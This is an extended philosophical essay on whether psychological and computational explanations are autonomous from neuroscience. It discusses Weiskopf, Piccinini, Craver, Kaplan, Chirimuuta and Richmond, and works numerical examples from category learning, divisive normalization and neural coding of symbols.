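In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Daniel Weiskopf argues that a model can explain how people perceive or classify things even if its components don't correspond to separate parts of the brain. This defense of psychological explanation doesn't rely on examples such as octopuses or silicon brains. He accepts that neuroscientists often explain things by describing mechanisms, but thinks that psychologists often explain in another way.

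One of his examples is ALCOVE, a model of how people sort things into categories. It stores an example of each thing it has met and compares new things with these examples. Each feature, such as shape or colour, passes through an "attentional gate" that sets how much that feature counts. In a simplified version with two features, the distance between two things is

*d* = *w* × (difference in shape) + (1 − *w*) × (difference in colour),

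where *w* is the share of attention that shape receives. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance, as *e*^(−*d*), and the probability of choosing a category is its share of the total similarity.

Suppose a new animal differs from a remembered cat by 1 in shape and 3 in colour, and from a remembered fox by 3 in shape and 1 in colour. With all attention on shape, its distances are 1 from the cat and 3 from the fox, which gives similarities of 0.37 and 0.05. The probability of calling it a cat is 0.37/(0.37 + 0.05), or about 88 percent. With all attention on colour, the two similarities swap, and the probability drops to about 12 percent.

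The gate explains why the same person classifies the same animal differently in different tasks. But Weiskopf sees no reason to expect a gate somewhere in the brain. Many widely scattered processes might together produce attention's effect on categorization. He uses the term functional abstraction for dividing a system by what its components do when those components don't match its anatomical parts.

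He describes two other techniques that break the link between a model and the brain's parts. Reification treats something as a stable object when no such object exists. For example, Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter's model of sentence comprehension has a limited supply of "activation", which stands for resources including neurotransmitters, metabolic support and the condition of the connections. Fictionalization goes further by adding a component that the modellers know to be unreal. JIM, John Hummel and Irving Biederman's model of object recognition, represents an object as an arrangement of simple solids such as blocks and cones. To tie together the features of each solid, it makes cells fire in synchrony through special links with effectively infinite speed. Hummel and Biederman say that this assumption is incorrect, but their model still matches human performance in several ways. Changing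 an object's size or position, or mirroring the picture, hardly affects recognition, while rotating the picture makes it worse.

Weiskopf considers the objection that such models merely describe behaviour. He answers that, unlike a summary of the data, they support predictions about what would happen if something changed. Investigators can alter attention by rewarding particular choices or adding distractions, and ALCOVE predicts the result. He then applies the tests that Carl Craver, a leading defender of mechanistic explanation, proposed for whether something is a real part of a mechanism. Such a part should have a stable set of properties, be detectable by several independent methods, respond to intervention, and exist under normal conditions. Attentional gates pass them all, although they need not have a particular location.

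This reply establishes that attention affects categorization, but not that it works by stretching and shrinking distances between stored examples, since another model might predict the same choices. The fictional links in JIM are a similar case. The model may explain why rotation makes recognition harder, but it cannot explain how distant cells come to fire together, which Weiskopf agrees remains poorly understood.

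Critics regard models like ALCOVE as mechanism sketches, incomplete descriptions of mechanisms that neuroscientists will eventually fill in. Weiskopf allows that this will be true of some models. For others, he expects that adding detail would only add functional detail, because the model's divisions don't match the brain's. His *Reductive Explanation Between Psychology and Neuroscience* gives an example from memory research. Psychologists distinguish memory for facts, for particular episodes and for one's own life, and at first they expected to find each in its own brain region. Imaging studies found that retrieving any of the three engages a common network that includes the left hippocampus. This finding is compatible with there being only one kind of memory, but also with the same regions doing different things on different occasions.

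### The record of psychology without neuroscience

Other defenders appeal to what psychologists have already achieved. Piccinini, in *Computation and Representation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, counts Fodor and Tyler Burge among the philosophers who hold that explanations that appeal to representations belong to an autonomous psychology. Burge bases his case, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), on the science of perception. Perceptual psychologists explain how people see an object's size or colour as constant while the light reaching the eye changes. They describe how the visual system gets from that light to a representation of the object, which may be accurate or inaccurate. Burge takes these representations to be as real as anything else in a successful science, whether or not anyone can describe them in neural terms.

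Bayesian models of perception show how much such an explanation can do. They treat perception as combining uncertain evidence with prior expectations. People tend to see moving patterns as slower when the contrast is low. Suppose the visual system expects most things to be still or slow, and represents this by a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 9. If the evidence indicates a speed of 10 and its noise also follows a bell curve, the best estimate is

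10 × 9 / (9 + variance of the noise).

At high contrast the noise might have a variance of 1, which gives an estimate of 9. At low contrast it might have a variance of 9, which gives an estimate of 5. The illusion follows from a sensible way of handling poor evidence, and the calculation does not refer to neurons.

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Piccinini's 2020 book cites this record against Piccinini's call for psychologists to stop seeking computational explanations without worrying about neural computation. The reviewer points out that linguists and perceptual psychologists still routinely do this and often seem to succeed. Other sciences also explain phenomena without describing the underlying mechanisms. By the ideal gas law, a rise in temperature explains a rise in the pressure of a gas, even if nobody mentions molecules. Some details would also add nothing to an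 explanation. For example, an account of how printing presses work would not improve an economist's explanation of inflation.

The reviewer also thinks that neuroscience has contributed less to psychological explanation than Piccinini claims. Piccinini sketches an account of vision in which cells in the primary visual cortex detect edges, and the area as a whole computes the boundaries of objects. The sketch doesn't explain how the visual system distinguishes edges that are boundaries from those that are only folds in a sheet of paper. Proposals about how neurons might carry out Bayesian inference do address how the computation is done, but the reviewer thinks they are much less well confirmed than the psychological models they are meant to implement.

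Piccinini concedes that a Bayesian model may be somewhat explanatory as a mechanism sketch, and the reviewer reasonably asks why anyone should then discourage psychologists from building more such models. However, the record supports only part of the autonomy claim. Psychologists can produce good explanations without neuroscience, but decades of behavioural data did not produce agreement on whether search is serial or parallel. The gas analogy has a similar limit because, as the reviewer says, statistical mechanics did improve on the gas law.

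Knoll's updated version of autonomism tries to reconcile the view with mechanism. He distinguishes metaphysical autonomy, which concerns whether cognitive processes have explanatory power of their own, from epistemic autonomy, which concerns how scientists learn about them, and argues that cognitive science still has both. On his view, describing a neural mechanism explains how the brain implements a cognitive process, so it does not compete with the psychological explanation. This is persuasive about metaphysical autonomy, since finding a mechanism that carries out a serial search gives no reason to deny that the search is serial. Epistemic autonomy is harder to defend because it depends on whether neural evidence ever changes what psychologists ought to believe.

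### Coltheart's challenge

In 2006, Max Coltheart, a psychologist who studies reading and its disorders, asked whether brain imaging had yet produced any result that could decide between competing psychological theories, and concluded that it had not. One reason is that most psychological theories don't predict where in the brain anything will happen. If a theory of reading has two routes from print to speech but doesn't include their locations in the brain, no map of active regions can contradict it.

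John Jonides and colleagues replied in the same year that there were plenty of examples. Face perception is among the most popular. Psychologists had long disagreed about whether people recognise faces by a specialised process or by the same one they use for other objects. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues reported that part of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, responds much more strongly to faces than to other things, which looks like evidence for a specialised process. But Isabel Gauthier and colleagues then found that the same area responds more to cars in car experts and to birds in experienced birdwatchers, which suggests that it might specialise in whatever people are expert at recognising. Psychologists also already had behavioural evidence. Turning a picture upside down disrupts the recognition of faces more than that of most objects, and some people with brain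 damage can no longer recognise faces but still recognise other things. Imaging made the specialised process more plausible and gave researchers a place to study it, but it did not show how people recognise a face.

Research on categories offers a better answer to Coltheart. Exemplar models such as ALCOVE compare a new item with remembered examples, while prototype models compare it with an average member of each category. Both can account for the same choices, and Weiskopf reports that the debate had reached a stalemate. Mack, Preston and Love (2013) noticed that the models still differ on how closely each item matches what is in memory, which behaviour doesn't show. They calculated this match under both models and compared it with people's brain activity as they sorted the items. For many participants the activity fitted the exemplar model better, though a substantial minority seemed to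 use prototypes or a mixture.

This result is not conclusive, because it depends on the assumption that the measured activity follows the degree of match. It is still what Coltheart asked for, because it favours one psychological theory over another that makes the same behavioural predictions. It also shows how the two fields can work together, since the neural data were useful only because psychologists had already built two precise models, neither of which had to include brain regions.

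The autonomy claim is therefore wrong if it means that neural evidence has no bearing on which psychological explanation is correct. A 2014 post on the Brains blog, *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, is roughly right to give up autonomy of method but keep autonomy of explanation. Psychologists can often find a good model from behaviour alone, and the model can remain explanatory once its neural basis is known, but a neural recording could still show that it is false. There is no remaining reason to accept the ownership claim. The distinct-form claim is still in dispute, since it depends on whether a model like ALCOVE is a complete explanation of its own kind or an unfinished description of a mechanism.

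## Why do critics say that computational explanations must answer to neural mechanisms?

Sternberg's explanation of how people search a short list doesn't mention neurons. Computational chauvinists consider an explanation like this complete, and different in kind from a description of the brain. Their critics, above all Gualtiero Piccinini, Carl Craver and David Kaplan, think it describes the brain incompletely. In their view, the explanation is correct only if something in the person's brain carries out the steps it describes, and it improves as neuroscientists find out what that is.

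### Computation began with neurons

Piccinini uses history against the claim that computation belongs to psychology. McCulloch and Pitts proposed that the mind computes in 1943, as a theory about neurons, before the psychologists and computer scientists of the 1950s to whom many people trace the idea. They drew on computability theory, the mathematics of what step-by-step procedures can calculate, which Alan Turing and others had developed in the 1930s. They justified applying it to neurons on the grounds that a neuron either fires a spike or doesn't, which, as Richmond notes in *How Computation Explains*, lends itself to a description in 1s and 0s.

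In their theory, time passes in equal steps, and at each step a neuron either fires or stays silent. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fired at the previous step and none of its inhibitory inputs did. The connections between neurons never change.

Three such neurons can compare two signals. The first signal excites neuron C and the second inhibits it, so C fires only if the first is on and the second is off. Neuron D has the opposite connections. Neuron E fires if either C or D has just fired. E therefore fires two steps after the signals arrive if they differed, and does not fire if they matched. If we write each digit in binary, four copies of this circuit, one for each binary place, can test whether two digits are the same, which is the kind of comparison Sternberg's students had to make.

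McCulloch and Pitts proved that for any condition on earlier inputs stated with "and", "or" and "not", there is a network that fires exactly when the condition is met, provided that it doesn't have to fire when nothing else has. Loops of neurons can keep a signal going, which gives a network memory. They also stated, without a detailed proof, that a network with a tape to write on could compute whatever a Turing machine can.

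These results concern what a brain could compute if its cells followed the rules. Real neurons don't fire in sync, inhibition usually weakens a response rather than eliminating it, and synapses change with learning. Boone and Piccinini think the evidence suggests that neural computation is not, in general, digital.

This history undermines the ownership claim, but it doesn't show that psychologists need neuroscience. Probability theory began with gambling, but people who use it today don't need to study gambling. To show that psychological explanations depend on neural mechanisms, Piccinini needed an argument about what those explanations describe.

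### Box diagrams as unfinished mechanisms

Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that functional analyses are mechanism sketches, with gaps still to fill. Craver had warned that some gaps are easy to overlook because words like "encode", "process" and "represent" name a kind of activity without specifying what the activity is. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a post on the Brains blog, Piccinini concluded from the mechanism-sketch view that psychologists describe aspects of the same mechanisms that neuroscientists describe.

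Psychologists often draw a functional analysis as a row of boxes joined by arrows. Sternberg's would look like this:

encode the test digit → compare it with each remembered digit → decide whether any matched → pull a lever

| Box | What the response times suggest | What an investigator would still have to find |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Takes the same time however long the list is | The activity that stands for the test digit |
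| Compare | Happens once per remembered digit, at about 38 milliseconds each | The cells that hold the list and the circuit that compares |
| Decide | Happens once, after the scan | The activity that preserves a match until the scan ends |
| Pull | Takes the same time however long the list is | The route from the decision to the muscles |

"Compare" names an activity, and something must perform it. The diagram is false of a student if nothing in her brain compares digits, however well it predicts her response times. If something does compare them, the diagram already describes part of a mechanism, and an investigator who then identifies the cells involved adds detail to Sternberg's explanation rather than replacing it with a different kind. The investigator can also use the diagram to narrow the search, by ruling out any circuit too slow to make 25 to 30 comparisons per second.

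The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro used the same experiment against this argument. Sternberg explained the equal slopes for "yes" and "no" answers by a scan that continues after a match, and it is hard to see what naming the cells would add. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, defends Piccinini and Craver but concedes this case to Shapiro. She also exempts explanations of general types of behaviour, because different mechanisms may produce the same type. Her version of the argument covers only the full explanation of a single event, such as a student pulling a lever at a particular moment. That explanation must include everything that made a difference to the event, including the neurons. The argument survives in this form but applies to little of psychology, because psychologists rarely try to explain single events. Sternberg, for example, averaged over many trials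 and eight students.

Rumana also raises a doubt about these single events, because pulling a particular lever was correct only under Sternberg's instructions. If he had swapped the levers' meanings, the same movement, from the same neurons, would have been a mistake. If psychologists explain how people manage to respond correctly, they have to include the task as well as the mechanism. Rumana thinks this would make functional analysis a separate kind of explanation if tasks exist independently of the mechanisms that perform them, which she doesn't try to prove. A mechanist could reply that the instructions are part of the mechanism's context, and Boone and Piccinini already accept that investigators must often study a system's context as well as its parts.

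Another critic, in *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question*, objects that Piccinini and Craver argue from what functional analyses should be to what they are. This seems right about Sternberg, whose analysis was not meant as a partial map of the brain. But all these objections leave standing one step of Piccinini and Craver's argument, that a box diagram may fully answer a psychologist's question and still be false if nothing in the brain, whether one region or many scattered processes, performs the steps.

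### Kaplan's mapping requirement

In *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, Kaplan turned this idea into a test for models. His model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M, holds that a model explains a phenomenon to the extent that:

(a) the model's variables correspond to identifiable components, activities and organizational features of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon, and

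(b) the dependencies that the model posits among these variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

Sternberg's formula, 397 + 38*s* milliseconds, predicts response times, but critics say it explains them only if its terms correspond to something in the brain, such as a comparison that lasts 38 milliseconds. A serial and a parallel model can predict the same times, so accurate predictions can't make one of them the explanation rather than the other. If a person's brain makes its comparisons one after another, the serial model explains the response times, even if the parallel model fits them equally well.

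The phrase "to the extent that" makes explanation a matter of degree, so JIM, the model of object recognition with infinitely fast links, can still explain something through its other components. Kaplan and Craver published a version of the requirement in the same year without that phrase. It reads as though every variable must correspond to something real, in which case JIM would fail it entirely.

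Kaplan allows modellers to leave out details that they don't know or that would make the calculations impractical. But he thinks a more accurate and detailed model explains better, other things being equal. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, calls this assumption "more details the better".

In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model that explained the rise and fall of voltage during a neuron's spike by changes in how easily sodium and potassium ions cross the membrane. They did not know what let the ions through. Later researchers discovered channels in the membrane that open and close with the voltage. Kaplan and Craver treat this discovery as an example of how a sketch becomes a proper explanation.

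### The cognitive neuroscience revolution

Boone and Piccinini claim that most researchers who study cognition already work this way. They call the change a revolution because the older framework gave psychologists and neuroscientists separate jobs. From the late 1980s, neuroscientists began to borrow behavioural tasks from psychologists, and imaging let both groups measure brain activity while people performed them. Computational neuroscientists built models around known anatomy and physiology.

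In the older framework, a single neural level implemented a single cognitive level. Boone and Piccinini replace these two levels with many. Brain areas consist of smaller circuits, which consist of cells, and at each level the parts together implement what the larger system does. Circuits can therefore implement a brain area's computation while cells implement the circuits' own computations. Marr, by contrast, used "implementation" for a single bottom level.

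On this view, facts about parts and facts about computations constrain each other. For instance, a neuron can't fire again immediately after a spike, so it fires at most about 1,000 times per second. In the 38 milliseconds of one of Sternberg's comparisons, it could produce no more than about 38 spikes. At 40 spikes per second, it would produce one or two. A circuit would not have time to measure one cell's firing rate accurately before each comparison, so a fast scan probably relies on many cells at once.

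Boone and Piccinini support their claim by citing the careers of leading psychologists. John Anderson spent years modelling thought as a set of "if … then" rules with no neural constraints, and later co-wrote a paper arguing that theories at different levels should constrain one another. Stephen Kosslyn used behavioural evidence to argue that people form picture-like mental images, and persuaded many more of his colleagues once he had evidence from brain imaging and patients with brain damage. Boone and Piccinini admit that the debate about mental images isn't entirely over.

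These careers show that psychologists found neural evidence useful, but not that every explanation without it is defective. Many linguists and perceptual psychologists still work without it. "Revolution" fairly describes cognitive neuroscience but exaggerates the change in the study of the mind as a whole.

### Divisive normalization

Chirimuuta based the best counterexample to Kaplan's requirement on Heeger's normalization model of cells in the visual cortex. The model comes from neuroscience, so critics can't blame the counterexample on psychologists who ignore the brain.

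Heeger was trying to explain an anomaly called cross-orientation suppression. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had explained a cell's preference for bars at a particular angle by the way it combines signals arriving from the eye. On their account, laying a horizontal bar across a vertical one should not affect a cell that prefers vertical bars. Experimenters found that the cell's response drops, which is puzzling because, as *Effect of Cross-Orientation Normalization on Different Neural Measures* notes, the second pattern produces little or no response by itself.

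In Heeger's equation, a cell's response is *E* / (σ² + sum of all *E*). *E* is the cell's drive, the response it would have without normalization, and the sum covers the local pool, including this cell. The constant σ² determines how strong the input must be before the response begins to level off. With a drive of 10, a constant of 10 and no other cell active, the response is 10/20, or 0.5. A crosswise bar, used as a mask, adds 10 to the pool but nothing to this cell's drive, so the response falls to 10/30, or 0.33.

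The division also preserves information about the angle of a bar when its contrast changes. Suppose a faint bar gives two cells drives of 10 and 5. The pool is 15, and each drive is divided by the pool plus 10, so the responses are 10/25 and 5/25, or 0.4 and 0.2. If a stronger bar at the same angle raises the drives to 100 and 50, the responses are 100/160 and 50/160, or about 0.63 and 0.31. The first response is still twice the second, so later cells can recover the angle from the ratio. If the cells instead had a fixed ceiling of 40, the strong bar would push both to 40 and the ratio would be lost.

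In 1994, Carandini and Heeger proposed that neurons carry out the division through shunting inhibition, in which inhibitory cells open channels in a neuron's membrane so that excitatory current leaks away before it can raise the voltage much. If this were the whole mechanism, a drug that blocks GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter in the cortex, should abolish cross-orientation suppression. When experimenters tried such a drug, the suppression remained.

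Carandini and Heeger considered other mechanisms, as Kaplan would expect. But researchers were finding that the normalization equation also fitted cells in the retina and the auditory cortex, the sense of smell in flies, and the effects of attention. In 2012, Carandini and Heeger concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all of these. They called normalization a canonical neural computation, meaning a standard operation used in many parts of the brain.

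### Why so many circuits divide

Chirimuuta argues that the mechanism of any one circuit can't explain why so many different circuits perform the same operation. Carandini and Heeger wrote that the explanation "has to do with computation, not mechanism", meaning that different circuits perform the same operation because it solves similar information-processing problems.

One such problem is redundancy. In a natural image, neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness, and a change in contrast affects many cells together. In the example of the faint and strong bars, both drives rose tenfold, so anyone who knew one could predict the other. If a pair of cells passed on these drives unchanged, much of their activity would carry the same information. After the division, both responses rise by only a little over half. In 2001, Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli showed in simulations that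 normalization makes the responses of visual and auditory neurons more independent of one another, so together they can carry more information.

Chirimuuta calls this an efficient-coding explanation. We can use it to work out what would have happened if things had been different, which mechanists themselves accept as a mark of explanation. If natural images had other regularities, a different form of normalization would be more efficient, and we should expect different responses in the visual cortex. Some of these adjustments happen over short periods, as cells adapt to what an animal is seeing. The explanation does not specify the channels or transmitters that carry out the division.

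Her second example fits Kaplan's requirement even less well. Neuroscientists use a Gabor function, a pattern of stripes that fades away from its centre, to describe the region of the visual field to which a cortical cell responds. None of the function's parameters corresponds to a part of a neuron or circuit, so by Kaplan's standard the model only describes the data. But a Gabor function also minimises the combined uncertainty about where a pattern is and how closely spaced its stripes are. This is a reason to expect cells that have to convey both to respond this way. If they had to convey only position, we would expect a different pattern.

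Efficient-coding explanations assume that evolution, development or learning tends to make circuits efficient. But a circuit may have a benefit without existing because of it, and normalization has many possible benefits. *Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields* derives normalization's division from a different benefit, estimating what is in the world from noisy signals. The derivation doesn't depend on how neurons carry out the division, though the paper also describes a plausible circuit. An efficient-coding explanation therefore needs evidence that its proposed benefit is the one that shaped the circuit.

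### Evidence or the word "explanation"?

Kaplan replied to arguments of this kind in a later chapter, *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation*. He maintains that the variety of circuits doesn't justify a separate, non-mechanistic form of explanation. A natural defense is that each circuit still divides by some mechanism, even if the mechanism differs between circuits. Wajnerman Paz (2017), in *A mechanistic perspective on canonical neural computation*, argues that the prevailing interpretation of these models is already mechanistic.

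Boone and Piccinini reply that mechanists never needed maximal detail. They distinguish a sketch, which omits details that nobody yet knows, from a schema, which omits details on purpose. The Hodgkin-Huxley model began as a sketch. Researchers now know about the ion channels, but they can still leave those details out so that the model covers more kinds of neuron. On this view, the normalization equation could also be a schema, because it describes inhibition among neighbouring cells at a level where many circuits are alike.

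Chirimuuta anticipated this reply. She grants that one could read the equation this way, but thinks this reading misses why neuroscientists group such different circuits together. In a footnote, Boone and Piccinini set aside models that concern only the content and efficiency of a neural code, because these models don't try to explain how a system's parts produce its capacities. Both sides therefore accept that different circuits can perform the same division, that an account of efficiency doesn't explain how a circuit works, and that recordings could show that the equation is wrong.

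Their remaining dispute is mostly about the word "explanation". No recording could settle whether an account of why a circuit performs division is a computational explanation in its own right. Kaplan originally made a stronger claim, applying his requirement to every explanatory model in computational neuroscience. But efficient coding explains something about these cells by any ordinary standard. His requirement is reasonable for models of how a system works, but too restrictive as a condition on all explanation.

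The dispute with defenders of autonomy, by contrast, is about evidence. Neural data can correct the description of the computation as well as supply its mechanism. In Heeger's equation, every cell in the pool counts equally. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* instead estimated the pool from recordings of macaque monkeys looking at natural images, and found that cells responding to similar angles counted for more. If the cells that respond to the mask in the earlier example counted only half as much, the mask would add 5 to the pool instead of 10, and the response would be 10/25, or 0.4, rather than 0.33.

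Neuroscientists also want to know whether a given circuit divides at all. Subtracting 5 and dividing by 2 both reduce a drive of 10 to 5, but with a drive of 20, subtraction leaves 15 and division leaves 10. *Filter-based models of suppression in retinal ganglion cells* describes a continuing effort to distinguish the two operations and to link each to particular types of inhibitory cell. Researchers who treat normalization as a canonical computation are still interested in its mechanisms.

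Chirimuuta's example therefore offers little support to a psychologist who wants to ignore the brain. Neuroscientists discovered normalization by recording from neurons. Chirimuuta defends computational explanation as a distinct form of explanation, but she says it isn't wholly independent of mechanism.

### Computational explanation as borrowed tools

Richmond offers a different account of computational explanation, which doesn't require the brain to be a computer. Scientists often use tools from one field in another. They have modelled traffic jams with fluid equations and the spread of disinformation with epidemic models, without supposing that traffic is a fluid or disinformation a virus. Similarly, Richmond argues, cognitive scientists borrow concepts from computer science because these help them describe the causal processes behind behaviour.

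One such tool is functional abstraction, which keeps only the property of a part that matters to the larger system. An engineer who calls a high current 1 and a low current 0 ignores every other difference between currents. Another is the algorithm. Researchers explain colour vision partly by cells that compute a weighted difference between signals from two kinds of light receptor. This is ordinary arithmetic, but describing it as a step in an algorithm connects the light entering the eye with the colours a person can distinguish.

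Richmond still requires these explanations to describe real processes. He quotes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, who observed that predicting that the rabbit will appear is not the same as understanding the magician's trick. The same requirement gives him a short answer to the triviality arguments. A neuroscientist who claimed that brain data confirmed her model of memory merely because some mapping existed between them would, he says, "be laughed out of the lab meeting". She can take seriously only the mappings that fit what she already knows about which parts of the brain affect memory.

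If Richmond is right, critics of chauvinism can demand evidence about mechanisms without first defining computation. His account covers models of how behaviour comes about, but not explanations like Chirimuuta's, which concern why a system is the way it is. It is less clear that he can avoid the question of what computers are, because he expects computational tools to work best on systems that designers or natural selection have shaped to turn inputs into suitable outputs. That comes close to Piccinini's idea that computing is part of what a brain is for. Richmond replies that this expectation tells us where the tools are likely to be useful, and that a system doesn't have to be a computer for us to use them on it.

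## Does the nervous system have the hardware for symbolic thought?

If a psychological explanation is true only when something in the brain carries out its steps, then a theory of the mind could be false because the brain lacks the right parts. Gualtiero Piccinini thinks the language of thought hypothesis (LOT), one of the most influential theories in cognitive science, is false for this reason. LOT holds that some thinking uses internal representations whose parts combine as words do in a sentence.

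Jerry Fodor gave the language of thought hypothesis its best-known form in 1975. In his version, the brain processes thoughts much as a digital computer processes strings of symbols. Piccinini calls this version classical and argues in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* that nervous systems contain virtually none of the machinery it would require. If Piccinini is right, no neural mechanism carries out the computations that Fodor's theory posits.

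### What a classical language of thought needs

Anyone who can think that a dog bit a man can also think that a man bit a dog. According to the language of thought hypothesis (LOT), this is because both thoughts contain the same symbols in different arrangements. Digital computers show how a machine could process such thoughts sensibly without understanding them. A computer that holds "A or B" and "not A" can write "B" by following a rule about the form of the strings, whatever A and B stand for.

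To think symbolically, the brain would need discrete symbols. Piccinini takes this to mean that symbols consist of digits, which come in a definite order and belong to a limited number of types that the system can reliably tell apart. Printed letters are like this, since each one is a particular letter, such as A or B, and not a mixture of several.

The brain would also have to keep track of which symbol fills which role, a task known as variable binding. Suppose two cells represent a dog and a man by firing at different rates:

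| | Cell 1 (spikes per second) | Cell 2 (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8 | 2 |
| Man | 3 | 9 |

If these cells represented both at once by adding the rates, they would fire at 11 and 11 no matter who bit whom. A second pair of cells solves the problem, with one pair for the biter and the other for the bitten:

| Thought | Biter cells | Bitten cells |
|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man | 8, 2 | 3, 9 |
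| The man bit the dog | 3, 9 | 8, 2 |

The same pattern represents the dog in either role, so the rest of the brain could recognise it in both, a property called role-filler independence. The example also shows that binding doesn't require digits, because these firing rates could vary smoothly.

Finally, most classical theories need a memory that the brain can write to, address and read. A computer can store the number 14 at location 5 and later fetch it with an instruction that specifies only the location. The same location can hold any number, and the same adding circuit can use it. Other circuits have to keep track of where each item is stored and which operation comes next.

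### Versions of the hypothesis

To compare these requirements with the brain, Piccinini adds a level to Marr's framework between the algorithm and the hardware. This level is the computational architecture, the arrangement of parts such as processors and memory that allows the hardware to run the algorithm. Marr and Tomaso Poggio included it in 1976 under the name "mechanisms", but Marr left it out in 1982.

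Engineers can build the same computer architecture from vacuum tubes or microchips, so it doesn't depend on one material. But a machine with no parts that work as logic gates cannot have the architecture of an ordinary digital computer, and so cannot run that computer's algorithms. Neuroscientists can therefore rule out algorithms that psychologists have proposed, as well as fill in the details of how the brain runs others.

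Piccinini then separates several hypotheses that often go under the same name:

| Version | What it claims | What the brain must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Some mental states represent things as language does | Language-like representations |
| Computational | The brain also computes over these representations | Some machinery that combines and processes them according to their meaning |
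| Weak classical | The representations and computations are digital | Digital codes and components that process them |
| Moderate classical | Special-purpose digital processors are separate from memory | Digital memory, and circuits that keep track of its contents |
| Strong classical | The processors run stored programs | Circuits that also fetch and decode instructions |
| Nonclassical | The brain computes over language-like representations without digits | Neural signals and networks of the ordinary kind |

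Piccinini considers representations language-like if they have parts that work as subjects and predicates, these parts combine into the equivalent of simple sentences, and simple sentences combine into complex ones. The representational version does not cover how any of this happens.

Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, makes a similar distinction but defines the classical view without mentioning digits. He calls a system classical if the smallest items that have a meaning are also the smallest items that the computation operates on. In such a system, the symbol for "president" has no internal structure that affects the processing. In most neural networks, by contrast, many units together represent "president", and the computation operates on the individual units. The two cells in the dog example work this way, because neither stands for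 a dog by itself.

Chalmers rejects the classical version and accepts the representational one, which he thinks is hard to deny. People who judge that Biden is president and that Biden is from Delaware presumably use the same representation of Biden in both judgements.

### Why spikes are not digits

Piccinini objects to classical symbols but accepts neural representations. In his blog post *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, he points out that neuroscientists first posited representations in the nineteenth century, long before cognitive psychologists did. He argues that neuroscientists can now observe, measure and manipulate representations, an argument he first made with the neuroscientist Eric Thomson. He defines a representation as an internal state that belongs to a system of states that vary with things outside. The states must be causally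 connected to those things, but also able to occur in their absence and to guide behaviour.

Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings, and groups of these cells can fire again in the same order later, when the rat is resting somewhere else. Researchers can record this activity, but they have to manipulate it to show that it guides the rat's behavior.

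Piccinini thinks these real representations are the wrong kind for the classical language of thought (LOT) hypothesis. In *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), Piccinini and Bahar hold that neural processes are computations in a generic sense, but neither digital nor analog. Digital computation uses strings of digits, while analog computation uses continuous signals, such as a smoothly varying voltage. McCulloch and Pitts treated all-or-none spikes as digits, but spikes affect other cells mainly through their rate and timing, which both vary by degrees.

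Timing also makes it hard to read spikes as a string of digits. Suppose a neuron fires at 3, 14 and 21 milliseconds, and we divide time into five-millisecond slots, writing 1 for a slot with a spike and 0 for one without. If the first slot starts at 0 milliseconds, the first five digits are 10101. If it starts at 2 milliseconds, they are 10110. A computer's clock determines when each slot begins, but neurons don't fire in step with anything so precise.

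Engineers can build digital circuits without a clock, so the nervous system's lack of one doesn't settle the question. Such circuits have another way to mark where one digit ends and the next begins, but nobody has found an equivalent in ordinary spike trains. In the 1990s, some researchers looked for precisely repeated groups of three or four spikes, which might have served as a code. Piccinini reports that these patterns were statistical artefacts.

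Spike trains aren't continuous signals either, because they consist of separate spikes. Piccinini and Bahar conclude that neural computation is "sui generis", a kind of its own, and needs its own mathematical theory. Maley (2018) argues instead that brains may well be analog computers, which he defines as systems that manipulate analog representations. A firing rate that rises with the brightness of a light might be such a representation. Piccinini accepts Maley's main conclusion, given how Maley defines "analog", so they disagree mostly about what the word means. If either is right, neural signals are generally not digital, though Piccinini leaves open whether there are exceptions.

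### The case against the classical version

Defenders of classical LOT often argue that the brain must be a classical machine because some other kind of machine could not do what people do. For example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple two-layer networks cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the output cell fires when the sum of its weighted inputs exceeds a threshold, *t*. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so *t* is at least 0. It must fire when either input is on alone, so each weight is greater than *t*. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds *t*, and the cell wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

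Adding a middle layer of cells solves the problem, as in McCulloch and Pitts's circuit for comparing two signals. Piccinini's reply to all arguments of this form is that the failure of one kind of network doesn't show that the brain is classical, because other networks might succeed.

Some defenders also say that people with unlimited memory could in principle follow any program, as a universal computer can. Piccinini answers that a machine could store and follow instructions without encoding them digitally. Brains are also finite, so a very large finite-state automaton could match what they compute. Engineers could build such an automaton in many ways.

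Since behaviour can't settle the architecture, he turns to neuroscience. His main evidence against every classical version, including the weak one, is that spike rates and timing are graded. The brain also uses location to carry information. For example, neighbouring columns of cells in the visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. This might resemble the position of a digit in a number, except that the activity in each column varies by degrees and the columns blend into one another. The operations don't look digital either. A typical neuron adds up inputs from thousands of synapses over continuous time, and many chemical signals alter its response.

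Other evidence applies only to the moderate and strong versions, which separate processors from memory. When a computer adds 14 and 3, the addition does not change the adding circuit. In the brain, the synapses that process a signal also store information and change as the animal learns. Classical processors also need clear boundaries, but a brain region often contributes to several abilities, and different regions can contribute to the same one. The weak version could be consistent with this evidence, because it allows the brain to be one huge undivided automaton, but Piccinini thinks it then explains very little.

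The most serious objection is that large populations of neurons might form a digital system even though single neurons don't. Voltages inside a computer also vary continuously, yet engineers use them to build digital circuits. Piccinini replies that engineers manage this only by placing and timing the parts very precisely, so that voltages between those for 0 and 1 don't affect the result. He sees no evidence of comparable precision in the brain, whose wiring mixes order with randomness, and he thinks the activity of whole populations remains graded.

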